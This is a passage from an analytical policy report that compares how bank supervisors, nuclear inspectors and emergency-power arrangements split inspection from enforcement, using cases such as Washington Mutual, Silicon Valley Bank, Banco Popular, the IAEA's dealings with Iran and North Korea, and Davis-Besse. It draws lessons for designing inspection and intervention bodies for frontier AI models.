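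Washington Mutual, a savings bank with about $300 billion in assets, failed in September 2008 while the FDIC had both powers available. Its main supervisor was the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS), a Treasury bureau that Congress later abolished. The Treasury and FDIC Offices of Inspector General's *Evaluation of Federal Regulatory Oversight of Washington Mutual Bank* (2010) reports that OTS examiners recorded 545 findings, many about loose lending. About 18% of their criticisms between 2003 and 2006 repeated earlier ones. Yet OTS largely relied on the bank's own system to track whether it had fixed problems. It kept the bank's overall rating at 2 until February 2008 and never took formal enforcement action. In March 2008 it asked the bank's directors for a resolution, and a Washington Mutual official drafted the text, which did not mention the systemic problems in earlier findings.

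The FDIC had a full-time examiner assigned to the bank throughout, in a position somewhat like an embedded evaluator's, but it needed OTS's permission to bring in anyone else. Under an agreement between the agencies, the FDIC had to show that the bank posed a heightened risk or was deteriorating, and it needed the access to show this. OTS refused a request in 2006, then granted access two months later on narrow terms. In 2007 OTS admitted FDIC examiners but didn't let them review the home loan files, which they wanted to see because they were worried about lending standards.

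By the second quarter of 2008, the FDIC had given Washington Mutual the worst grade on its own internal scale and believed the bank needed another $5 billion in capital. FDIC officials briefly considered enforcement, but decided it would be easier to persuade OTS to lower its rating. The director of OTS sat on the FDIC board, which would have needed to approve any action. The agencies disagreed about the rating from May until 18 September, when OTS agreed to lower it to 4. Depositors were already leaving, and OTS closed the bank a week later. The FDIC sold it to JPMorgan Chase at no cost to the insurance fund, having estimated that a liquidation would cost about $41.5 billion and empty the fund.

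OTS had the information and authority to act against Washington Mutual but was unwilling to do so. The FDIC's case is less clear. It had too little information and could use its enforcement power only after delays, but until 2008 it also thought the bank's 2 rating was appropriate because borrowers were still paying. The inspectors general accept that it is speculative to say earlier enforcement would have saved the bank. Prompt corrective action never applied, because Washington Mutual remained well capitalised until the day it closed.

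### Do different supervisors see the same bank differently?

One failure cannot show whether supervisors differ in general. Comparing their average ratings cannot either, because banks choose their charters and may seek out a lenient supervisor. *Inconsistent Regulators*, by the economists Sumit Agarwal, David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi, avoids this problem by using the rotation between state and federal examiners. Under a 1994 law, the rotation follows a calendar, so federal examiners have no special reason to arrive when a bank is in trouble.

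In the examinations the economists studied, from 1996 to 2010, federal examiners made 62% of all downgrades and 69% of the more serious ones, to a rating of 3 or worse. They made only 45% of upgrades, so state examiners were partly reversing federal downgrades. The gap was widest for the management component, where examiners have the most room for judgment. Under federal supervision, banks also held more capital and reported more bad loans, but their lending grew no more slowly.

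The gap between federal and state ratings seems to have done harm. Banks whose federal ratings had been harsher than their state ratings by one standard deviation more than usual were 40% more likely to become severely distressed later. The paper does not present this as proof of causation, and most of the banks were small, with average assets of $95 million to $160 million in 1996.

State supervisors were more lenient where local unemployment was high, which suggests that they worried about the local economy. They were also more lenient where they had too little money and too few skilled staff. The economists found no sign that examiners went easy on banks in the hope of being hired by them. State supervisors were therefore short of both the will and the knowledge to be strict, even though they applied the same rules as federal examiners.

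A second comparison covers the periods before and after the rotation began. Before it, state and federal examiners both examined these banks in every cycle. Once they took turns, the banks' ratings improved relative to those of similar national banks and savings institutions, and the share of bad loans the banks reported fell. A second inspector seems to add more when both inspect at the same time than when one stands in for the other.

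### Silicon Valley Bank

At Silicon Valley Bank, the Federal Reserve held both powers as the main federal supervisor, and no other agency blocked it from using them. The bank grew quickly on deposits from technology companies and put much of the money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. The *Executive Summary* of the Federal Reserve's own review found that supervisors failed to appreciate some of the dangers and were slow to act on those they saw.

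The bank had 31 open findings when it failed in March 2023, about three times as many as similar firms. In November 2021 examiners issued six findings on liquidity but left the liquidity rating at satisfactory. Staff had rated the bank as satisfactory only that July, and they asked whether it would be reasonable to change the rating so soon. They noticed weaknesses in how the bank managed interest-rate risk in 2020, 2021 and 2022, but did not issue a formal finding on the subject until November 2022.

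Supervisors then spent more than seven months preparing a memorandum of understanding, an informal measure, and the bank failed before they delivered it. One cause of the delay was the handover between offices within the Federal Reserve itself. Its regional bank in San Francisco examined Silicon Valley Bank, but staff in Washington had to approve enforcement against a bank of that size. San Francisco could formally change ratings on its own, but its supervisors usually sought Washington's agreement.

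In interviews for the review, Federal Reserve staff described pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before acting. They had told Silicon Valley Bank in 2021 to expect a memorandum about its information technology, but dropped the memorandum because they thought policymakers would not pursue it. The Federal Reserve's inspector general examined the failure separately in *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023). According to the law firm Davis Polk, the inspector general was more critical of the supervisory staff than the first review was, and did not blame a less assertive culture set from above.

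On either account, supervisors had the power they needed. Their knowledge was incomplete, since they did not treat interest-rate risk as material until late 2022. Where they did have the knowledge, they kept gathering more information instead of acting.

Silicon Valley Bank failed too quickly for any of the slower steps. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion on 9 March 2023, and managers expected to lose over $100 billion more the next day, for a total of about 85% of the bank's deposits. By comparison, Washington Mutual had lost $19 billion over 16 days. California's banking department closed Silicon Valley Bank on 10 March, and the FDIC became receiver. The supervisor had wasted the 16 months between the liquidity findings and the failure, but the handover to the body that closes banks took almost no time.

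### A higher threshold for findings in 2026

US supervisors have since raised the bar for intervention. In August 2026 the OCC and the FDIC issued a rule, effective 2 November, that defines an "unsafe or unsound" practice. Crowell & Moring's *OCC and FDIC Redefine "Unsafe or Unsound Practices"* (2026) notes that this is the first binding definition of the phrase, which is the basis for most formal orders. A practice now counts only if it departs from generally accepted standards of prudent operation. It must also either have materially harmed the bank's finances or be likely, if it continues, to harm them or present a material risk of loss to the insurance fund. Some courts had relied on a broader description from 1966, under which abnormal risk or loss only had to be among the "possible consequences".

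Examiners' private findings are changing too. Under the standard that the two agencies proposed in October 2025, an examiner may issue a finding only for a violation of banking law or an imprudent practice that could reasonably be expected to cause material financial harm. Anything less is an observation, which the agencies may not treat as a finding. In December, before the rule was final, the FDIC told examiners in a memo to restructure or close findings that did not fit the new focus, according to Bloomberg Law's *FDIC Tells Staff to Narrow Bank Examinations Ahead of Final Rule*. The FDIC is now ending two older types of finding and will convert or close those still outstanding, Consumer Finance Monitor reports. The Federal Reserve did not join the rule but has adopted comparable standards through guidance.

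Opponents told the agencies that by the time harm is likely, it is often too late to prevent it. Some added that the standard would miss low-probability, high-impact risks. The agencies replied that the 2023 failures showed the need to focus on material financial risks.

Both sides can cite the list of open findings at Silicon Valley Bank. Thirteen of the 31 concerned information technology and data, and only one concerned interest-rate risk, so examiners' attention had arguably drifted. But others criticised the board, the internal auditors and the risk-management programme. Those weaknesses let the bank ignore its interest-rate risk, and under the new standard an examiner would have to link them to material financial harm before issuing a finding.

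The wording matters for AI because many of the harms that worry governments are improbable for any single model. An authority that could act only when harm was likely would be unable to address most of them.

### Three keys and a 24-hour court review

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 created a separate procedure for taking over financial companies whose collapse could damage the wider economy, including the parent companies of large banks. Usually, the boards of the Federal Reserve and the FDIC must each recommend the takeover by a two-thirds vote. The Treasury secretary, after consulting the president, must also determine, among other things, that the company is in default or close to it and that an ordinary bankruptcy would seriously harm financial stability.

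If the company's directors consent, the FDIC becomes receiver. If they object, the Treasury secretary secretly petitions a federal court in Washington. The judge has 24 hours and can consider only whether the secretary was arbitrary and capricious in concluding that the firm is a financial company and is in default or in danger of it. If the judge does not rule in time, the takeover goes ahead. The company can appeal, but the appeal does not halt the takeover. Such a short review could stop a takeover that had no real basis, but the judge would hardly have time to retest the evidence.

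Regulators did not use the procedure in 2023, but they did use a rule that requires the same approvals. The FDIC normally has to choose the cheapest way of dealing with a failed bank, which can leave large depositors unprotected. To make an exception, it needs two-thirds votes from its own board and the Federal Reserve's, and then the Treasury secretary's approval. Silicon Valley Bank closed on a Friday, and the agencies announced the exception that Sunday. Requiring several approvals need not cause long delays, at least when everyone fears the same outcome. Rescuing depositors is also easier to agree on than seizing a company against its will.

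### Banco Popular's last two days

In the euro area, the handover comes earlier. The European Central Bank (ECB) supervises large banks and decides whether one is "failing or likely to fail". The ECB sends its finding to the Single Resolution Board, an EU agency that plans for bank failures. If the board decides that no private solution would work and that the public interest calls for resolution, an orderly takeover outside ordinary insolvency, it draws up a scheme. The European Commission, and in some cases the EU's member governments, then have 24 hours to object.

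The ECB, as inspector, cannot block an intervention just by staying silent. The board can tell the ECB that it intends to make the finding itself, and may do so if the ECB has not acted within three days.

Banco Popular, a large Spanish bank weighed down by bad property loans, was the first to go through this process, in June 2017.

| Time | Step |
|---|---|
| Monday 5 June | Short of cash, Popular asks Spain's central bank for emergency loans, then asks for more. It receives only part of what it needs. |
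| Tuesday 6 June | The ECB consults the resolution board and finds that Popular is failing or likely to fail. Popular's own directors tell the ECB the same. |
| Overnight | Spain's resolution authority seeks buyers. Santander, a larger Spanish bank, offers €1. |
| Wednesday 7 June, soon after 5 a.m. | The resolution board sends its scheme to the Commission. |
| About 6.30 a.m. | The Commission endorses it. |
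| Later that morning | The Spanish authority carries out the sale, and Popular's branches open as part of Santander. |

The ECB acted because Popular was running out of cash, although its capital was above the minimum. Shareholders and holders of its riskiest bonds lost everything. A hurried valuation for the resolution board had put the bank's worth between minus €8.2 billion and plus €1.3 billion, so even in banking the key number can be very uncertain when the decision has to be made.

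This speed was possible because the resolution board had begun preparing a sale several days earlier and the Commission could follow its deliberations as an observer. Such preparation depends on the inspector sharing its concerns before making a formal finding.

The short final check left it unclear who had legally made the decision. Investors sued the resolution board, but in 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that they should have challenged the Commission, because its endorsement made the scheme binding. The Commission is therefore the body that answers for the decision in court, although it had formally had the scheme for little more than an hour.

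By 6 June 2017, the ECB had the knowledge, power and will to act. It is harder to say whether it could have acted sooner, because declaring that a bank is failing causes it to fail.

### Credit Suisse

Switzerland gives the Swiss Financial Market Supervisory Authority (FINMA) all the powers that the euro area splits among separate authorities. It examines banks, orders them to change and can put them into resolution. FINMA reports that it conducted 108 on-site reviews at Credit Suisse between 2018 and 2022, which produced 382 points that required action. It also completed several enforcement proceedings against the bank.

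FINMA therefore knew a great deal and acted on some of it, but never used its strongest measure. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that it said afterwards that it needed stronger powers. This is partly right, because FINMA could not fine banks. But in 2017 it had eased the bank's capital requirements, a decision that a parliamentary inquiry later criticised and that extra powers would not have prevented.

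When customers rushed to withdraw their money from Credit Suisse in March 2023, FINMA, the Swiss financial regulator, had a resolution plan ready. The Swiss authorities instead arranged a takeover by UBS, the country's other large bank, partly because they feared that resolution would unsettle markets abroad. That fear may well have been justified. But a body that holds every power can come to consider one of them too dangerous to use, and its warnings then carry less weight.

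### A trigger that model risk lacks

A capital ratio has several advantages as a trigger. Banks calculate it by common rules, from accounts that examiners can check. A lower figure is always worse, and the law attaches a consequence to each threshold. The ratio also measures the cushion that protects the insurer from the loss the rule is meant to limit.

Even so, it did not trigger the end of any of the four large banks described here. Washington Mutual, Silicon Valley Bank, Popular and Credit Suisse all met their capital requirements when depositors lost confidence. Accounts can take months to show a loss, but a run takes days. Capital thresholds probably do more to limit forbearance towards banks that decline slowly, such as the invented bank with the bad property loans.

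AI models have no agreed equivalent. The computing power used in training can be measured, but it indicates only scale, and a smaller model can be more dangerous than a larger one. A test score depends on the access and effort behind the test, and it does not show how likely misuse is or how much damage would follow. Legislators also had a record of many bank failures to consult when they chose the 2% line, and no such record exists for models. Rosenbacke and colleagues, whose AI proposal copies parts of bank supervision, therefore borrow its principles but not its thresholds. They add that fixed rules do not remove discretion, because someone still has to define the trigger and verify that a case meets it.

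Receivership is also hard to copy for AI models. When a bank fails, a buyer can keep its deposits and branches going while the old owners bear the losses. A new owner would not make a dangerous model safe, and a closure would affect the model's users much more than it did Popular's depositors.

The 90-day clock is easier to transfer to AI because it needs only a clear starting point. A law could start it when an AI evaluation body formally finds that a model has a dangerous ability, and allow the model to stay in use after the deadline only if a second body agreed. But the evaluators would know that their finding started the clock, and might be reluctant to make it. Under OTS's own guidance, a rating of 4 created a strong presumption of formal enforcement, and OTS resisted giving Washington Mutual that rating until a week before the bank failed.

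Letting either of two inspectors start the countdown to intervention would reduce this problem. The FDIC's internal grade for Washington Mutual fell to "high level of concern" in the first quarter of 2008, about six months before the bank closed, but that grade had no legal effect. The change would also cause more false alarms, and nobody yet knows how many there would be with AI models.

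## How nuclear regulation divides inspection from enforcement

International nuclear regulation divides inspection from enforcement. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear sites but has little power to punish a state that breaks its commitments. Only the UN Security Council can impose binding UN sanctions or authorise force. States can also shut IAEA inspectors out, and sometimes do, whereas bank examiners can enter a bank without its managers' consent. The United States combines the two powers for its own reactors, which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) both inspects and can order to shut down.

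### From an inspector's finding to the Security Council

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) recognises five members as nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France. It forbids all other members to acquire nuclear weapons and requires them to accept safeguards, the accounting and inspection system that checks whether anyone has diverted nuclear material to weapons. Their safeguards agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) generally follow its model text, *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), known by its document number, INFCIRC/153.

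Under the model, a state keeps accounts of its nuclear material and inspectors check them with their own measurements. For each plant, or part of a plant, the Agency then calculates the material unaccounted for:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 200 kg of highly enriched uranium, receives 60 kg and ships out 50 kg. It should have 210 kg left. If inspectors measure 207 kg, then 3 kg is unaccounted for. Measurement error could explain that gap if the measurements are typically wrong by 2 kg, but would almost never explain it if they are typically wrong by half a kilogram. To judge how much material matters, the Agency treats highly enriched uranium containing 25 kg of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, as roughly enough for one weapon.

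Under Article XII.C of the IAEA Statute, the Agency's founding treaty, inspectors must report any breach they find to the Director General, who must pass the report to the Board of Governors, a body of 35 member governments. If the Board finds non-compliance, it must call on the state to correct it at once. It must also report the matter to all Agency members, the UN Security Council and the General Assembly. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Noncompliance Reporting and the Iran Case* describes this process as automatic in theory, because the Statute uses "shall" at each step.

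In practice, the Board has a good deal of choice. The Statute sets no deadline for the report. When inspectors cannot tell whether material has gone missing, the model agreement provides only that the Board "may" report. The Board also decides whether to find a country non-compliant. When South Korea admitted in 2004 to undeclared enrichment and plutonium experiments, the Board treated them as a serious concern but did not find non-compliance. By 2022 it had found only six countries non-compliant.

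### What the Agency can do alone

The Agency can demand action from a state but has few ways to enforce the demand. If the Board decides that a step is "essential and urgent" for verification, it can call on the state to take it without delay, even during a formal dispute. The Board can also cut off the Agency's technical aid and ask for the return of equipment and materials. On the Board's recommendation, a two-thirds majority of the Agency's General Conference can suspend a persistent violator's membership rights. A state that needs nothing from the Agency can withstand all of these measures. Fischer, Szasz and Goldblat observe that nuclear safeguards have practically no formal sanctions behind them beyond those in the Statute.

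Inspectors have even less authority inside a plant. The model agreement forbids them to operate a facility or direct its staff, so they have to ask the operator to carry out anything they want done. They may attach seals, which reveal tampering but do not prevent it.

A state can also reject individual inspectors. The IAEA Director General's report *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) recounts that two inspectors mistakenly took some pages describing Iran's Fordow enrichment plant back to Vienna. The Agency returned the pages and expressed regret, but Iran barred both inspectors from further work there. The Agency considered the decision unjustified but could not overrule it.

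If routine visits leave questions unanswered, the Agency can ask for a special inspection of other places. This also requires the state's agreement, although the Board can intervene when the matter is urgent.

### North Korea and Iraq

North Korea's safeguards agreement took effect in April 1992. The Agency's samples soon suggested that the country had separated plutonium more often than it had declared. In February 1993 the Agency asked for a special inspection of two sites that seemed to hold waste from this work. North Korea refused, and in March it announced that it would leave the NPT. On 1 April the Board found North Korea in non-compliance and voted to report the finding to the Security Council.

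The Council responded in May by urging North Korea to comply. China, which could have vetoed anything stronger, abstained. In October 1994, after direct talks with the United States, North Korea agreed to freeze its plutonium programme, and IAEA inspectors monitored the idle plants for eight years.

When the freeze collapsed in late 2002, North Korea expelled the inspectors and then declared that it had left the treaty. The Board reported North Korea to the Council again on 12 February 2003. The Council imposed no sanctions until October 2006, five days after North Korea tested a nuclear device and more than thirteen years after the first referral. The inspectors had done their job, but the Council had mostly chosen not to use its power to act.

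After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council itself ordered inspections in Iraq. The inspectors uncovered a secret nuclear weapons programme, even though Iraq already had a safeguards agreement. The IAEA concluded from this and from its experience in North Korea that checking only the material that states declared was not enough. In 1997 its Board approved the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access in states that accept it.

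In November 2002 the UN Security Council declared Iraq in breach of its duty to disarm, gave it a final opportunity to comply and sent inspectors back after almost four years away. The IAEA handled nuclear weapons, and a separate UN commission handled chemical and biological weapons and missiles. On 7 March 2003 IAEA Director General Mohamed ElBaradei told the Council that, after three months of intrusive inspections, inspectors had found no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons programme. He added that documents supposedly showing Iraqi uranium purchases from Niger were forgeries.

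The inspectors left on 18 March, and a US-led coalition invaded Iraq two days later without a further Security Council resolution. American investigators later concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear weapons programme in 1991. Separating inspection from enforcement had helped the Agency report a result that the most powerful member of its Board did not want. But the Agency referred its findings to the Security Council for enforcement, and this arrangement could not restrain governments willing to act without the Council.

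### Iran from 2003 to the strikes of June 2025

An Iranian opposition group exposed secret nuclear sites in August 2002, and during 2003 IAEA inspectors established that Iran had hidden enrichment work for about 18 years. The IAEA's Board delayed a finding of non-compliance while Britain, France and Germany negotiated with Iran. It made the finding in September 2005 and reported it to the Security Council in February 2006. The Council demanded in July 2006 that Iran stop enriching uranium, and imposed its first sanctions in December.

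A 2015 deal suspended UN sanctions on Iran in return for limits on enrichment and closer inspection. Its drafters made sure that no member of the Security Council could veto the sanctions' return. If a participant complained of a serious breach, the sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them suspended, and any permanent member could veto that vote. The 90-day rule for failing US banks similarly makes intervention the default.

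The United States left the Iran nuclear deal in 2018. Iran then expanded its enrichment and in February 2021 stopped applying the Additional Protocol. Inspectors had been asking since 2019 about uranium traces at sites Iran had never declared.

In a resolution adopted on 12 June 2025, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (IAEA, 2025), the Board found that Iran's failure to cooperate over those sites constituted non-compliance, and that the Agency could not verify that Iran had diverted no material. The Board put off deciding the "timing and content" of the report to the Security Council.

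Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites the next day. The United States joined in, and the strikes lasted until 24 June. The Agency stopped its inspections at once and withdrew all its inspectors by the end of the month for their safety. On 2 July Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation.

The attack interrupted a potentially important inspection. Iran had just told the Agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, and Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) reports that inspectors were due there on the day the strikes began. In November 2026 the Agency still did not know the plant's exact location or whether it held nuclear material.

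The Agency also could not verify Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60%, which it had estimated at 440.9 kg before the strikes. That amount contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, a little over ten times the 25 kg yardstick, so officials say it would be enough for ten weapons if Iran enriched it further. Under its own guidelines, the Agency should check such material every month.

### The return of sanctions and a late referral

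Britain, France and Germany started the 30-day procedure in August 2025, and the sanctions returned in late September. Six Council resolutions were reimposed, according to *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (Kitsell, 2025), a statement for the three countries and the United States. The procedure did not depend on the Board, which had still not reported its finding of non-compliance.

Inspectors regained some access that autumn. The Director General, Rafael Grossi, told the Board in November that inspectors had visited many of the undamaged sites, according to an IAEA (2025) transcript. The Board then passed a resolution asking Iran to account for its enriched uranium. *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* (Davenport, 2025) reports that Iran responded by cancelling an agreement on how inspections would resume at the bombed sites.

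A second war began on 28 February 2026. In June the two sides signed a memorandum to end it, and Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026) reported that Grossi expected inspections to go ahead. In the Agency's next reporting period, Iran did not let inspectors into any nuclear facility.

On 9 September 2026, almost fifteen months after its finding, the Board voted to report Iran to the Security Council. The vote was 23 to 3 with 8 abstentions, and Russia, China and Niger voted against (Murphy, 2026, *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*). In their joint statement, the sponsors called reporting Iran a "mandatory obligation" and acknowledged that the Board had deferred it at one meeting after another to give Iran time (UK government, 2026, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran*). They concluded that waiting had not improved Iran's cooperation.

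The referral imposed no sanctions by itself, and Russia and China can veto new ones. They also dispute the restored sanctions, arguing that the Security Council's authority over the matter lapsed in October 2025. Anadolu's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026) reports that on 17 September 2026 the two countries vetoed an extension for the experts who monitored those sanctions, although eleven members voted in favour. The 2015 deal protected the return of sanctions from a veto, but not the monitoring of compliance.

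| Case | Finding | Referral to the Security Council | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea, undeclared plutonium | 1 April 1993 | 1 April 1993 | The Council urged compliance in May 1993 but imposed no sanctions |
| North Korea, expelled inspectors | 12 February 2003 | 12 February 2003 | First sanctions in October 2006, after a nuclear test |
| Iraq | No evidence of a revived nuclear programme, 7 March 2003 | Inspectors reported directly to the Council | US-led invasion on 20 March 2003 |
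| Iran, hidden enrichment | 24 September 2005 | 4 February 2006 | First sanctions in December 2006 |
| Iran, undeclared sites | 12 June 2025 | 9 September 2026 | Military strikes from 13 June 2025; no new Council measures by late November 2026 |

### Credibility without access

The Agency's reputation survived Iraq well. It had reported accurately under heavy pressure, and in 2005 it shared the Nobel Peace Prize with ElBaradei. A different UN commission, which inspected Iraq's other weapons during the 1990s, came out with a worse reputation. It relied on staff and intelligence from member governments, and press reports in 1999 revealed that American intelligence had used it to spy on Iraq. In December 1998 the United States and Britain bombed Iraq hours after inspectors left, citing the commission's report that Iraq was not cooperating. Iraq then kept out both the commission and, despite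 the Agency's better reputation, the Agency's inspectors, apart from brief annual checks.

Something similar has happened in Iran. Most governments still distinguish the inspectors from the politics around them. Russia and China condemned the 2026 referral, complaining that the Board was politicising a technical matter. The referral's sponsors told the Board that Grossi's team had "done their job" and that the Board should now do its own.

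Iran does not treat inspection and enforcement as separate. Its officials have called the June 2025 resolution a pretext for the attack that followed. Israel had prepared its strikes well before the vote, so the finding probably didn't cause them, but Iran had little reason to treat the timing as a coincidence. In November 2026 it told the Agency that talks on monitoring could not proceed while the US president was threatening its nuclear facilities. According to *Iran’s nuclear chief* (2026), from the Iranian state outlet Press TV, the country's nuclear chief went further and ruled out inspections of threatened or attacked sites unless the Agency condemned the strikes.

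Iran also expressed concern about confidentiality, after the United States offered up to $20 million for information on Iran's nuclear programme. An inspector's record of where a country keeps its uranium would be useful to anyone planning to bomb those sites, even if the inspector has no part in the decision.

However, a government with something to hide would give the same reasons. Iran was also restricting inspectors years before the strikes on its enrichment plants, so fear of force can't explain all of its conduct. Still, the strikes left the Agency knowing less. Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, reports that the only inspections in the quarter before the Board's November meeting were at the undamaged Bushehr power station.

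Separating inspection from enforcement seems to have protected inspectors' standing with third parties better than it protected their access. People are more candid with an inspector who can't punish them only if they also believe the findings won't lead others to do so.

### The 1974 split that left both powers together

The Atomic Energy Commission regulated nuclear power in the United States until the mid-1970s. A 1954 law also required it to encourage the industry's growth, and critics accused it of neglecting safety as a result. In 1974 Congress abolished the commission and divided its work between two agencies. Promotion and research went to an agency that later became part of the Department of Energy, and safety regulation went to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which opened in January 1975.

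This split separated regulation from promotion but left inspection and intervention together. The NRC writes safety rules, licenses reactors, inspects them and enforces the rules. In 2024, Congress moved the NRC slightly back towards the older model, which combined regulation with promotion, by telling it to revise its mission statement so that regulation would not unnecessarily limit the use of nuclear energy.

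Since the late 1970s the NRC has stationed resident inspectors at nuclear plants. They work on site every day and have free access to the plant, much as an embedded evaluator does inside an AI company. The NRC normally reassigns them within seven years, which limits the long relationships that Tirole expects to encourage favours.

Resident inspectors don't close plants themselves, but their agency, the NRC, can suspend or revoke a licence. If public safety requires it, the order can take effect at once and the operator gets its hearing afterwards. In March 1987 the NRC ordered the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania to shut down after learning that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty. That case was easy to explain to the public, but the danger at Davis-Besse, in Ohio, was a matter of probability.

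### Davis-Besse

Control rods, which slow or stop the nuclear reaction, enter the Davis-Besse reactor through metal tubes called nozzles in its thick steel lid, or head. The cooling water contains boric acid, which can corrode that steel if it leaks. In early 2001, a plant in South Carolina found cracks running around some of its nozzles. If a nozzle broke off, the reactor could eject a control rod and lose cooling water through the hole.

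In August the NRC asked operators of the most vulnerable plants to inspect their nozzles by 31 December 2001 or justify waiting. Operators had found cracks at every other US plant of Davis-Besse's design. Davis-Besse's owner, FirstEnergy, still wanted to keep the reactor running until refuelling at the end of March 2002. NRC staff were not persuaded and drafted an order to shut it down by 31 December.

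They never issued it. In late November FirstEnergy offered to stop on 16 February and take extra precautions until then, and the staff agreed.

After the reactor stopped, workers found cracked nozzles. On 7 March they also found that leaking boric acid had eaten a pineapple-sized cavity into the reactor's head. The acid had gone through about six inches of carbon steel, leaving only a thin stainless-steel lining to hold back the high-pressure water. *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by GAO, the congressional audit office, ranks this as the industry's most serious safety issue since the Three Mile Island accident of 1979.

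The NRC's Inspector General, who investigates the agency from an independent office within it, reported on 30 December 2002. According to ENR's *NRC Chairman Blasts IG Report on Ohio Nuclear Plant*, the main finding was that staff had allowed a delay of about six weeks, largely because they worried about what a shutdown would cost FirstEnergy. The Inspector General also concluded that staff had in effect wanted absolute proof of a safety problem before they would close a plant, whereas their legal standard required reasonable assurance that the plant was safe.

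Meserve (2003) replied for the commissioners in *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse* that one of the five findings was partly correct and the others were "unjustified, unfair, and misleading". The NRC (2004) later complained that a draft of the congressional auditors' report was also unbalanced.

The argument about motive is hard to settle because staff also had technical reasons for accepting the February date. Under either explanation, combining the powers to inspect and enforce did not prevent the NRC from holding off, even though it had evidence that cracks were likely and an order ready to sign.

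Nobody at the NRC knew about the cavity, which had been growing for years. The delay over the order accounted for only the last few weeks of that growth. A resident inspector had been on site, and GAO (2004) reproduces a picture of rust and boric acid on the head that this inspector saw during refuelling in 2000. The agency did not recognise what the deposits meant. FirstEnergy had also misled the NRC about how thoroughly the company had inspected the head, and in 2006 it agreed to pay $28 million to avoid prosecution. Daily access gave the NRC a chance to find the corrosion, but the agency also needed someone who could interpret what they saw and truthful information from the company.

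The NRC became much stricter once the cavity was known. Under a letter of 13 March 2002, cited in NRC (2002), FirstEnergy needed the agency's approval to restart the reactor. The company now had to justify reopening it, whereas in the autumn officials had needed to justify closing it, and it stayed shut for two years. The NRC had the power to inspect and to intervene throughout, but the default had changed from running the reactor to keeping it shut. An AI authority may likewise be much more willing to keep a new model off the market than to withdraw one that people already use.

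### An "IAEA for AI"

In May 2023, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote that the most advanced AI projects would eventually need something like an IAEA. This body would be able to inspect systems, require audits, test whether developers met safety standards and restrict deployment. The IAEA has no power equivalent to restricting deployment. A body modeled more closely on it would report developers' violations and leave the response to governments.

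Even that weaker body could be useful. The IAEA's experience shows states will often admit foreign inspectors to sensitive sites if the rules protect their secrets. Under the model agreement, the Agency may ask only for the minimum information it needs and must keep it confidential. It must also be willing to study especially sensitive designs on the state's own premises, so the documents never leave the country. An AI inspectorate could examine model weights on a developer's servers under a similar rule. Its reports would also give rival governments a shared account of the facts, even if they disagreed about what to do.

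The analogy is weakest on counting. Nuclear accounting works because removing uranium from a site leaves a shortfall there. A thief who copies a model's weights leaves the original intact, so a stocktake would show nothing missing. Advanced AI chips are a better equivalent, since inspectors could count them and check the total against sales records. But the chips may be training a forbidden model or running an ordinary chatbot, and inspectors would have to examine the computation to tell which. A finding about a model's abilities also involves more judgment than a shortfall in kilograms, which would make it easier for a reluctant board to dispute.

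International inspection also depends on consent. Most NPT members accepted inspection as part of a bargain that gave them access to civil nuclear technology, while the five nuclear-weapon states accept it only voluntarily. An AI treaty on the same pattern would subject countries without frontier models to inspection and largely exempt the United States and China, where most of the leading developers are. States can also leave the NPT on three months' notice, as North Korea did. Within one country, the government can require companies to admit inspectors whether or not they consent, so the NRC is the closer model for domestic regulation.

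The veto makes an international response harder still. Each of the Security Council's five permanent members, which are the same five nuclear-weapon states, has one, so the United States or China could block any measure against its own developers. A treaty could reverse the vote, as the 2015 Iran deal did, so that a restriction took effect unless the Council voted to lift it. But the permanent members accepted that arrangement for Iran's nuclear programme, and they would be much less likely to accept it for their own AI companies.

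The nuclear system may also be too slow for AI. The IAEA aims to detect missing highly enriched uranium within a month, since turning the metal into a weapon takes time. Someone with access to a model's weights could copy them within hours. The IAEA's Board took fifteen months to forward the finding on Iran, and a frontier developer could release several new models in that time. An AI inspectorate would therefore probably need its own power to order a short interim measure, such as a pause on access to the weights while it investigated. The IAEA offers no precedent for such a power.

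## How emergency powers divide declaring, acting and ending

Emergency law lets governments act at once and settle later whether the action was justified, which the IAEA cannot do. About nine in ten national constitutions provide for emergencies, and 99 governments declared one during the first wave of covid in the spring of 2020.

Emergency powers involve declaring an emergency, using the extra powers, reviewing how they were used, and ending the emergency. If one person controls all four steps, little prevents a temporary measure from becoming permanent.

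### The Roman dictatorship

In a crisis, the Senate of the Roman Republic could propose that the two consuls, Rome's chief executives, appoint a dictator. The appointing consul could not choose himself. The dictator served a nonrenewable term of at most six months. Ackerman (2004), in *The Emergency Constitution*, counts about ninety dictators in three centuries and reports that none overstayed. A dictator had the power of life and death, but he depended on the Senate for money and could not start an offensive war.

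*The Law of the Exception* (Ferejohn and Pasquino, 2004) treats the separation between declaring an emergency and exercising the powers as central to the Roman model. A consul who declared an emergency handed authority to someone else, so he had good reason not to declare one unless the danger was real. The same incentive could also have made consuls wait too long.

*States of Emergency in Liberal Democracies* calls the Roman dictatorship "widely cited but ill understood". The dictatorship's time limit lasted only as long as Roman politics supported it. Sulla revived the office in 82 BC after a long gap and held it without a fixed term, and Julius Caesar became dictator for life in 44 BC.

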